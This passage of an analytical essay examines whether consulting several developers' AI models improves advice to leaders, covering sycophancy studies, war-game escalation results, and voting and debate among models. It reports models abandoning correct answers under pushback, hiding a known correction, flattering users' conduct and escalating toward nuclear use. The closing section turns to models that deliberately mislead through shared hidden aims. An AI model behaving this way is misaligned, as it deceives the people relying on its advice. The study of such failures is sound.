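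Models also gave similar management advice in a study described by Fortune (2026). Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, chose between two responses to common business dilemmas in 15,000 simulations. One dilemma was whether to use technology to replace workers or to help them do their jobs. The researchers expected the choices to vary if the models considered each company's situation, but the models usually favoured the same strategy. The researchers called this "trendslop" because the preferred options sounded like fashionable management ideas.

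A fashionable option can still be right for most companies, so agreement alone doesn't show that the advice was bad. A stronger test would be to change one fact that should reverse the decision, such as leaving the company with only three months of cash, and check whether the models stop recommending long-term growth. If they all still recommend it, consulting a second model won't help an executive, whether or not the executive mentions that fact.

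### Where recommendations differ

Smaller tests give mixed results. For *Every AI model has the same “controversial” take on humans* (2026), ModelCompare asked 12 current models from ten developers for their most controversial opinion of humans, three times each. It classified 29 of 35 answers as saying that people care more about belonging than about truth. But it grouped the answers loosely. For example, it included a GPT-6 Astra reply about people making "convenience look like principle", which is closer to selfishness than to belonging.

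Models disagree more when they have to name and rank particular things. In Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026), the developer of a website that asks 12 models for their top three of anything, from castles to books, analysed the site's first few hundred questions. Each model got full credit for naming an item in the same position as the consensus of the other 11, and half credit for naming it in a different position. Scores ranged from 0.32 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.59 for a DeepSeek model, where 1 would mean complete agreement.

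The five Chinese models averaged 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the six American ones. Distillation is a possible reason, since a model that learned from several others might settle on their most common answers. But the Chinese models also make up five of the 12 on the panel, so their own answers affect the consensus they are scored against. Most of the 12 models were cheap, small versions. An unusual answer from one of them may not be a better one. For example, Gemini once recommended painting a bedroom terracotta when the other 11 suggested green, cream or greige.

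Assistants that search the web can differ even more. In a study by the New Zealand agency The Optimisers, 76 people asked ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot the same three questions from their own accounts. The Marketing Association (2026) reports that each assistant favoured a different provider for KiwiSaver, the national retirement savings scheme. The assistants also differed on power companies but largely agreed on accounting software.

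Copilot relies on OpenAI's models, so its disagreement with ChatGPT probably came more from search results or Microsoft's own instructions than from separate training. Mitchell (2026) notes in *AI search answers vary widely across major platforms* that the participants also repeated the questions in ChatGPT's temporary mode, which lets researchers compare its answers under different conditions. If one assistant's favourite changes between sessions, a different favourite from a second assistant may be due to chance rather than a different judgement.

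### The tariff formula

Chatbots' policy advice became news in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most countries. Observers soon worked out that the government had divided the American trade deficit in goods with each country by the value of the goods imported from it, then halved the result, with a minimum tariff of 10%. If the United States bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $60 billion, the ratio would be 40% and the tariff 20%.

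The government's published formula looked more sophisticated:

**tariff before halving = (imports − exports) / (ε × φ × imports)**

Here ε is how strongly imports respond to prices and φ is how much of a tariff reaches those prices. The government set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25, so their product was 1 and they had no effect.

Users of X, and then the technology site The Verge, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all suggested a version of this calculation when asked for an easy way to set tariffs that would put American trade on an even footing. The reports do not show that officials got the formula from a chatbot, although some people inferred this. The people who wrote the prompts already knew the formula, and a request for an easy method based on trade deficits leaves few other options. An official could have arrived at the same ratio without a chatbot. Any chatbot that searched the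 web could also have found the formula in news coverage.

The episode shows how the wording of a question can produce agreement. Many economists objected that a trade deficit doesn't measure a country's trade barriers, because deficits arise for many ordinary reasons. An official who asked four chatbots for a simple formula would have seen them agree on the arithmetic, and might have missed the dispute over whether to use a deficit at all. Researchers could test how much the wording mattered by asking models without web access how a country should set tariffs, leaving deficits out of the question, and counting how often the ratio appears.

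### Simulated crises

Foreign-policy tests have found both large differences between developers' models and biases that the models share. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios on subjects such as military escalation, intervention and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did.

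Yet all the models also treated countries differently, often in the same direction. They tended to recommend less escalation and intervention to China or Russia than to the United States or Britain. A British minister who compared Gemini with GPT-4o would notice that one was more aggressive, but not that both might have given a Chinese minister more cautious advice. The minister could check for this by asking the same question with the country's name changed.

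The models' shared tendencies look more worrying in longer simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models played the governments of eight fictional countries. All five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Because one model played all eight countries in each simulation, the results show how a model responds to copies of itself, which may differ from how it would advise a leader facing a human opponent.

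In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set models from rival developers against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Their styles differed, but none chose to give way or withdraw, even under severe pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. The models may have played to win because they recognised that this was a game with no real casualties. But human leaders have backed down in real nuclear crises, as Nikita Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962. If models also fail to suggest retreat when they advise real governments, a president who consulted all three might not hear the case for it.

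## Do they all tend to agree with the person asking?

An opponent of President Lee Jae Myung accused him of getting a biased answer by asking a biased question. Consulting models from several developers doesn't solve this problem, because people usually give them all the same wording, documents and hints about the answer they want. These shared inputs can make the models err together even if their developers share no training text, raters or methods.

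Suppose a minister is thinking of closing a railway line, and half of such plans are good and half are bad. If the minister asks, "Should we close this line or keep it?", each of three models supports a good plan 80% of the time and a bad plan 20%, and their errors are independent. If the minister instead writes, "This line wastes public money, so I've decided to close it. Do you agree?", each model supports a good plan 95% of the time and a bad plan 70%.

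| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three models support the plan | 26% | 60% |
| Chance that the plan is good if all three support it | 98.5% | 71.4% |
| Chance that the plan is good if one model, asked alone, supports it | 80% | 57.6% |

Unanimous support is more than twice as common with the leading question as with the neutral one, but it is weaker evidence that the plan is good than a single model's support when the question is neutral. Opposition is stronger evidence when the question is leading. A plan that a model opposes is then bad 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the neutral question.

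The minister's lean also makes the models' errors correlated. Suppose ministers lean the right way on half of their plans, and a lean against a plan has an equal and opposite effect to a lean in favor. Each model is then wrong 5% of the time when the minister leans the right way and 70% of the time when the minister leans the wrong way. Two models are both wrong on 24.6% of questions, compared with 14.1% if their errors were independent, so the error correlation is 0.45. Kohli's nine real models had an average correlation of 0.39 on one test, but the questions in that test didn't hint at a preferred answer. Tests without such hints may therefore understate how often models fail together when people with opinions consult them.

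Shared documents can also mislead all three models, just as shared evidence can mislead Dietrich and List's jurors. If the minister's briefing leaves out the cost of replacement buses, each model may recommend closing the line for the same bad reason.

### Sycophancy and how training produces it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking at the expense of accuracy. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses "framing sycophancy" to mean that a model uncritically accepts a user's framing of a question, including any mistaken assumptions in it.

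A model may also accept a false claim because it doesn't know the claim is false. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates this "uninformed deference" from true sycophancy, in which a model gives up an answer it knows. In the paper's tests, the GPT model showed true sycophancy in 17% to 19% of trials and uninformed deference in 14% to 15%. A second model that knows the answer can correct an error the first made from ignorance, unless it also gives in to the user.

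Because most people like agreement, training on human approval can produce sycophancy in any developer's models. Suppose that when raters compare two equally accurate replies during post-training, they choose the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A common training method maximises predicted approval, minus a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best solution is:

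**new odds of agreeing = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)**

If the model started out equally likely to agree or disagree and β is 0.1, the new odds of agreement are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model agrees 98% of the time. Real training doesn't fully reach this solution, and developers also reward accuracy. But the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model.

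An experiment on tone supports part of this explanation. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models before and after extra training to make them warmer. Their error rates afterward were 6.8 percentage points higher on plain questions and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. Most of the 11-point increase was therefore a general loss of accuracy, but about 4 points came from a greater tendency to accept the user's mistake.

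### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared people's replies with those of 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models endorsed users' conduct 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On 3,027 everyday requests for advice, people endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time, 48 points less than the models did. These rates exclude replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a clear side on only about 885 of the everyday requests.

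The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. This average doesn't show how much a second model would help, because two models that each side with the poster on 51% of posts could both be doing so on as few as 2% of posts or as many as 51%.

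To isolate the effect of the user's opinion, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, presented each of 30 decisions twice, with the user leaning in opposite directions. One decision was how to divide money between a savings account and shares. They sent the 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

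Some of this may be reasonable. A person who leans towards giving money away may care more about generosity, and good advice should take that into account. But the pattern held for every company's models, so someone with a strong leaning would probably find that a second developer's model favoured it too.

Models don't accept everything a user believes. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all rejected 11 myths about vaccines, even when the user was a "convinced believer". These myths are famous, so the models had probably seen many rebuttals.

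### Giving way under pressure

The University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes tests of seven older models in long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to repeat a false statement after the user had made it several times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more easily swayed on obscure topics, so models from different developers may well yield to users on the same questions. Some also switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement.

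Newer models have the same weakness. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published tests of up to 33 leading models on climate science. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by inventing evidence (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points (Das, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*).

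Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model eventually gave up its correct answers. This can't mean all of its correct answers, because a 35-point fall from about 90% would leave more than half of the answers right. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. But simple disagreement was always the first challenge, so it was used on the answers that were easiest to change before any other challenge was tried.

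Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, applied pressure for longer. They gave four developers' models 100 questions that rested on a false belief, for example that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 that rested on a stereotype. Another language model played a user who was mistaken but never backed down, and who found a new argument for each of up to 25 turns. These are the shares of questions on which each model ended up asserting the user's belief:

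| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-belief columns include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model never answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88% of the verdicts in a sample.

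The table also shows the minimum number of false beliefs on which all four models failed together. After 25 turns, the models had held out on 3, 8, 26 and 35 of the 100 beliefs. Even if no two held out on the same belief, that covers only 72, so all four failed on at least 28. After five turns, the four need not have failed together on any belief. A second model is therefore a better check for someone who objects once or twice than for someone who argues until the model agrees.

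Ignorance doesn't explain most of these failures. For models whose written reasoning the researchers could read, that reasoning still contained the correct answer in 50% to 89% of the analysed replies in which the model gave in to the user. In the traffic-light example, DeepSeek's reasoning called agreeing with the user a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained no correction.

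*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* found that each of the three models it tested was most vulnerable to a different kind of pressure. Llama, for example, was most likely to yield to emotional appeals. Someone who always argues in the same way might therefore find one developer's model firmer than another's.

An assistant can also pick up hints from earlier conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether stored memories of a user make a model sycophantic. The failure rate was 36% for GPT-5.2, 68.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 95.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 99% for Grok 4, so Gemini and Grok must both have failed in at least 94.5% of the test cases. When an assistant stores memories of the user, a neutral question may not be enough to hide what the user wants to hear.

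### What flattering answers do to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

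People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and, in most comparisons, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". If a leader consults two models and only one objects, the leader may therefore decide that the other gives better advice. People trusted a reply less when they knew it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

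In a more reassuring study by Conlon and Schwardmann, about 1,500 Americans said which way they were leaning on a decision, and some then talked to a chatbot before choosing. In the average conversation, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the person's leaning. Yet among people who talked to a chatbot, the choices of those with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than among people who had no conversation. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the reverse. The conversations probably had this effect because even slanted answers contained facts and counterarguments that the person had not considered.

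Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism. They had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so their results don't show that flattering advice is worse than none. Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice with no advice, but mostly on impersonal problems in which people had no past conduct to defend. A minister choosing between two unfamiliar options is more like their participants, while one defending a policy that has gone wrong is more like those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

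### Are powerful people more exposed?

None of these experiments tested heads of government or chief executives, so any answer about them is an inference. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, from tests of five models under several kinds of pressure. The models gave sycophantic answers 45% of the time on first contact when a user claimed authority, but 58% of the time in the test's "statement" condition, so a claim of authority was not the strongest form of pressure.

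Leaders may be more exposed for other reasons. A model can recognise a prime minister from the question, an attached speech or its stored memories, and the public record shows what that person already thinks. Leaders also often ask for advice after announcing a decision, when changing their minds is embarrassing. If their staff also hesitate to contradict them, and several chatbots agree with them, they lose one of their few remaining chances to hear an objection. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did, perhaps because they had learned to discount the flattery. An experienced official might discount it too.

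### How far sycophancy can be reduced

Developers can change how sycophantic a model is. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed a model to make users feel confident in their leaning, the share of considerations supporting it rose from 62% to 77%. Participants found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so developers may gain little by making models more flattering. However, Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery to criticism, so developers have a reason to keep it.

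Making a model check its own work can help too. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), six models all lost accuracy under false pressure, then recovered part of it when they reviewed and revised their answers. In the University of Arizona's tests, four of the seven models corrected all of their errors when they got a second chance. But a model that changes its answer whenever someone questions it would do the same, and would also abandon its right answers.

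More capable models are not reliably less sycophantic. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked 11 models to prove false mathematical statements. GPT-5, the strongest, produced a "proof" in 28.5% of cases. Models that were better at mathematics generally did this less often, perhaps because they are better at noticing false statements. That skill does not help on questions of judgement. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024, and making three models reason for longer had little effect.

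A company's newer models can also be more sycophantic than its older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 models an average sycophancy score of 1.43. The score rose to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. Anthropic's own tests, cited in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), show a small improvement, from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Those tests count unprompted praise, agreement and apology, so a low score doesn't show whether the model would keep its position with a user who argues for 25 turns.

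## Does pooling the answers of several models improve them?

Someone who asks several models the same question still has to combine their answers into one. Kristersson can do that by reading and weighing them, but products such as Perplexity's Model Council do it automatically, and the method of combining them affects the result.

The simplest way to pool answers is a majority vote. A router is a program that reads the question and picks the model most likely to answer it well, so the user sees only that model's answer. Another model can merge the answers into a new one, as Perplexity's synthesiser does. In a debate, each model usually reads the others' answers and may revise its own for two or three rounds before they vote.

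### The ceiling set by joint failures

Votes and routers both end with an answer that one of the models gave, so they fail whenever every model is wrong. No such method can be right more often than this:

**highest possible accuracy = 1 − joint failure rate**

The joint failure rate is the share of questions on which every model is wrong. Reaching the ceiling would take a perfect chooser, who always recognises a right answer when there is one. Subtracting the best model's accuracy shows how much choosing could add:

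**largest possible gain = best model's error rate − joint failure rate**

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen applied these limits to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. Chen argues that people who combine models usually look at the wrong number, the average error correlation between pairs. For three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine the joint failure rate, just as Kaniovski showed that they don't determine how accurate a vote will be. A version of Chen's proof needs only three models and four yes/no questions:

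| Question | Models that are wrong in case A | Models that are wrong in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 3 |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, which is the overlap expected if their errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore 0, but the joint failure rate is 0% in case A and 25% in case B.

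In case A, a majority vote would get only one question right, while a perfect chooser would get all four. In case B, both would get three. So when the joint failure rate is low, at least one model is usually right, but a majority vote may still not select its answer.

In Chen's main measurement, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). To calculate the rate that pairwise correlations would predict, Chen assumed that each model has a hidden score on each problem and fails if the score falls below a threshold. The scores are assumed to follow a bell curve and to be correlated between models. The predicted rate is 2.1% with one average correlation for all pairs and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair. The observed rate is more than twice as high as either prediction, though the exact ratio is uncertain because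 there were only 17 such problems.

A small set of problems that every model gets wrong would explain the gap. Suppose all models fail on the same 5% of problems, and each errs independently on 10% of the rest. Two models would then both fail on 5.95% of problems, and adding more models could not bring the rate at which all of them fail below 5%. A bell-curve prediction fitted to pairs of models would keep falling towards zero as the panel grew. Chen's data fit this pattern, since the prediction was accurate for two models and got steadily worse for larger groups.

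Some of the 17 problems may have faulty answer keys. This is less of a concern with Chen's programming test, which kept only problems for which the grader accepted a human-written solution. Eighteen models all failed the same 5 of its 63 problems (7.9%, with an interval of 2.6% to 17.6%).

The question format also affects how often every model fails. On 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models was always right. Chen then removed the options and put the questions to 18 models. Of the 79 questions with complete results, all 18 models failed on 10, or 12.7%. Part of the increase may come from using fewer models, and the figure ranges from 3.8% to 24.1% depending on how strictly the AI judges marked the answers. But a large panel will rarely all fail on a multiple-choice question, because even if 52 models guessed independently among four options, at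 least one would almost certainly be right. Leaders' questions rarely come with four options, so exams like the Colombian law test probably understate how often a whole panel would fail on leaders' questions.

### Picking a model for each question

On the mathematics problems, the best single model was right 83.6% of the time. Picking a correct model for each problem whenever there was one would have raised this to 94.8%. To gain any of those 11 points, a router has to predict which model is likely to be right on each problem.

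Chen tested four routers with 15 models on a mix of easier exams, where the best model scored 92.3% and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. The most successful router achieved 9% of the possible gain, with an interval from −67% to 50%, so it may have had no effect or lowered the score. Two others did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, read a description of each model's strengths and picked the best overall model every time.

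Chen's explanation is that a question's wording gives little indication of which model will be right when the leading ones disagree. But the trained routers had only a few hundred questions to learn from, and a company with millions of rated conversations might do better.

### When a vote beats its best member

A vote among three models overrules the best one only when the other two agree against it. On a yes/no question, this helps if the best model is wrong and harms if it is right. Suppose the best model is right with probability a, each of the others with probability b, and their errors are independent. The vote corrects the best model with probability (1 − a)b² and spoils its answer with probability a(1 − b)². These are equal when:

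**b/(1 − b) = √(a/(1 − a))**

If three models with independent errors take a majority vote and the best is right 90% of the time, the other two must each be right 75% of the time for the vote to match the best model's accuracy. If they are weaker, the user would do better to ask the best model alone. Shared errors usually raise this threshold, because the other two are then less likely to be right when the best model is wrong.

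In practice, most votes are less accurate than the best model in the group. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from the 15 models. On average, the vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on the easier exams and 10 points less accurate on a harder one.

Pooling works better when the models are about equally accurate. Chen took six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on the harder exam and compared votes among different models with votes among repeated answers from the best one. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers. With three answers per vote, the mixed group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and it was more accurate in all 60 of Chen's random splits of the data. On mathematics, where the different models' errors were more closely correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could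 have been due to chance.

### Averaging estimates

Averaging numerical answers can cancel errors that go in opposite directions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee a conference's participants drank. Fifteen publicly downloadable models gave about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The paper measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2.

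One study split each error into the model's average error on that question and the individual answer's deviation from that average. Pooling repeated answers from the same model can cancel only the deviations. For a typical model, the average error accounted for 91% of the variation, so pooling 30 answers gave an error only 1.7% lower than that of a single answer.

Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.906, and two answers from different models had one of 0.591. By Kish's formula, 30 answers from one model are worth 1.10 independent answers. For 30 answers from different models, the result is:

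**30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) = 1.65**

Some of this correlation arises because all 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. Two models that always answered "one million" would make identical errors without sharing any belief about the subject, because their answers would be compared with the same true values. But after the researchers removed the effect of this tendency, the models' average errors on each question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69.

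The researchers also checked for faulty answer keys. They flagged 29 questions (5.5%) where the models' estimates were close together but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. They could independently check the values for only four of these, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 questions reduced the typical shared error by only 5.3%, so faulty keys of this kind explain little of it. The check would miss a faulty key if the models' estimates were widely spread.

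These were mostly small models. The prompts asked them to reason through each problem, but the researchers switched off their extended thinking modes and limited the length of each answer. A leading chatbot that can reason at length or look up a figure might share fewer of these errors.

### Averaging forecasts

For probability forecasts, averaging has an advantage that holds however closely the models' errors are correlated. Suppose one model gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast is 75%, and its squared error is only 0.0625. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the two forecasts. The same relation holds for any number of models:

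**squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts**

By this measure, averaging the forecasts therefore does at least as well as picking one at random would on average, and it helps more when the forecasts are further apart.

Pooling can also beat the best individual model. Based on Spiro's figures, averaging the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini would have given a Brier score of about 0.15. The best of the three scored 0.161, and a model picked at random would have scored about 0.175. The gain is modest compared with the remaining gap to the Metaculus crowd, which scored 0.084.

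### Disagreement as a warning

Pooling can be useful even if it doesn't produce a better answer, because disagreement shows which answers need checking. The two advisers described earlier are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, with an error correlation of 0.5. They disagree on 16% of questions, and on those the first adviser is right only half the time. A minister could act on the answers they agree on and send the rest to a specialist. If the specialist is always right, the minister acts on a wrong answer 12% of the time, instead of 20% when relying on one adviser. With independent advisers that would fall to 4%, but the specialist would handle 32% of the questions.

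Real panels show the same pattern: Kohli's nine models were right much more often when they all agreed than their majority was overall.

Chen's results show how many of the best model's errors a large panel could expose:

| Test | Questions | Best model wrong | All models wrong | Best model wrong, another right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (67 models) | 330 | 54 | 17 | 37 |
| Programming (18 models) | 63 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
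| Multiple-choice science (52 models) | 130 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

On science questions, whenever the best model was wrong, at least one other model was right. But with 52 models, some weak model will disagree with almost any answer, so a single disagreement is a poor sign of an error. A user would have to look at how many models disagree, and which ones. A panel of three would miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms.

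### Letting the models debate

Debate and merging can produce a correct answer even when none of the original answers is correct, which choosing among those answers cannot do. For example, if one model makes a mistake in the first step of a calculation and another in the last, a model that reads both could find the correct answer. But once a model has read the others' answers, its own is no longer independent of them.

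*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in groups of three copies of one model. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point or less compared with a simple vote, and it made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the copies reconsidered their answers alone. The researchers also interrupted models that were about to change their answers and forced them to respond at once. In 65% of these cases, a Qwen model gave its new answer before writing any reasoning, so its written argument often justified a switch it had already made.

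Mixing developers doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had small models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral debate, and found that they often dropped right answers after reading wrong arguments. A group with one model from each developer did better after debate than in a simple vote on two of three tests, but it did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini alone on all three. On general knowledge, the group scored 57.8% in a vote and 63.4% after debate, while GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6%.

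Stronger teams come closer to their best member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, formed teams of four from Anthropic and OpenAI models of very different ability. The teams discussed 100 questions from each of five tests, then voted:

| Test | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
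| General knowledge and reasoning | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Very hard expert questions | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79% |

Discussion helped on every test, but the team never outscored its best member. The paper's main reported losses, 6.3% to 41.1%, look much worse because the paper measures them against always picking the best of the members' answers. Compared with the best single model, the teams lost 10.5 points on mathematics and 2 points or less on four other tests. Those smaller losses could be due to chance, since each test had 100 questions.

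In separate exercises, such as ranking equipment for survival on the Moon, Pappu and colleagues told the team which member had the expert information. The other members still tended to propose a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own, and teams that compromised more did worse. But compromising protected teams when the researchers told one member to sabotage the result, because it reduced the influence of that member's bad advice.

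### The dissenter who is right

A majority vote discards the correct answer when only the minority gives it. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), models from three developers debated 1,754 questions. The debate ended with two models against one on 39.1% of the questions, and the dissenter was right in 25.5% of those cases. Siding with the majority is still the better choice, but a user who ignores the dissenting answer will miss a correct one on about a tenth of all questions.

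He and colleagues then asked another language model to read the debates and decide when to overrule the majority. Its decisions did more harm than good, which they attribute to blind spots it shared with the debaters. This is a reason to be cautious about products that use one model to resolve conflicts between others. A simple statistical program did better using information about how the models had argued, such as whether the dissenter kept its position and introduced new evidence. It was right in 81.2% of the votes it overturned, though the researchers tuned it separately for each test, which probably inflates the result.

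A model that starts with the right answer can also switch to a wrong one before the vote. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small Qwen model judged answers. In 35% to 40% of the cases where the copies first disagreed, wrong arguments led a copy that had been right to change its judgment.

Some evidence suggests that mixed panels better protect dissenters who are right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had panels of three to seven models judge debates about little-known technologies and then deliberate. When all the judges were the same model, right minorities gave way more often than wrong ones, even though the right ones had been more confident. In mixed panels, wrong minorities gave way more often. But none of the methods for combining judgements significantly raised the models' accuracy, whereas weighted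 voting raised human panels' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

How often models abandon a wrong majority answer also depends on their ability. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested models that began on the side of a wrong consensus. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini switched to the right answer in 34% and 30% of cases, compared with 3.6% for a weaker Gemini model.

The most favourable result for debate between different models comes from *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which tried four debate methods on nine tests. With three of the four methods, a mixture of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored higher on average than either model debating with copies of itself. The best mixture averaged 80.0% on the seven tests that didn't involve programming. But asking GPT-4o-mini alone several times and taking its most common answer did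 slightly better, averaging 80.4% on the same tests.

On questions of opinion, debate rarely changes models' answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports debates on 50 political and social questions among committees of models, including one that mixed GPT with models from other families. Models instructed to be friendly strongly agreed in 71% to 96% of replies, while those instructed to be hostile did so in 10% to 19%. Yet the models ended with the option they had started with more than 92% of the time. An official who watched such a debate could mistake a tone chosen by the product's designer for real disagreement or consensus.

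### When the user can't tell which model is best

Pooling is most likely to beat the best single model when the models are about equally accurate and tend to fail on different questions. If one model is clearly better than the rest, a user who knows this should usually rely on it and treat disagreement from the others as a sign that its answer may be wrong.

Most users don't know which model is best. In the earlier example, one model is right 90% of the time and two are right 75% of the time, with independent errors. A vote is right 90% of the time, so it doesn't help someone who knows which model is best. Someone who picks one of the three at random is right 80% of the time and would gain 10 percentage points from the vote. The Colombian law exam shows the same effect with real models whose errors are correlated, where the vote scored about six points below the best model but almost ten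 above the average one.

Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimates support the same conclusion. Of 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, none was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. But 99.8% of the mixtures had a smaller error than the average for their members' single-model teams. For five models of similar accuracy, mixing reduced the error by 6.6%.

Published rankings only partly help in choosing a model, because the best model changes with the task. Among Chen's 15 models, Claude Opus 4.8 came first on the easier exams and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on the harder one. A minister asking about a railway closure has no comparable exam results to help decide which model to trust.

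## Would a second developer's model expose an adviser that misleads on purpose?

Comparing answers can catch an honest mistake because a model that has learned the wrong year for a treaty gives that year even if other models would give the right one. Deliberate deception can be harder to catch. A model misleads on purpose, whether or not it has human-like intentions, if it could have answered correctly but gives a misleading answer to serve some aim other than helping the user.

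If only one model has a hidden aim, an honest second model can contradict it. If similar training has given both models the same hidden aim, they can give the same misleading answer without communicating. If an outsider has planted false claims in sources that both models read, both can repeat those claims even if they are honest.

### Why average error correlation is a poor guide

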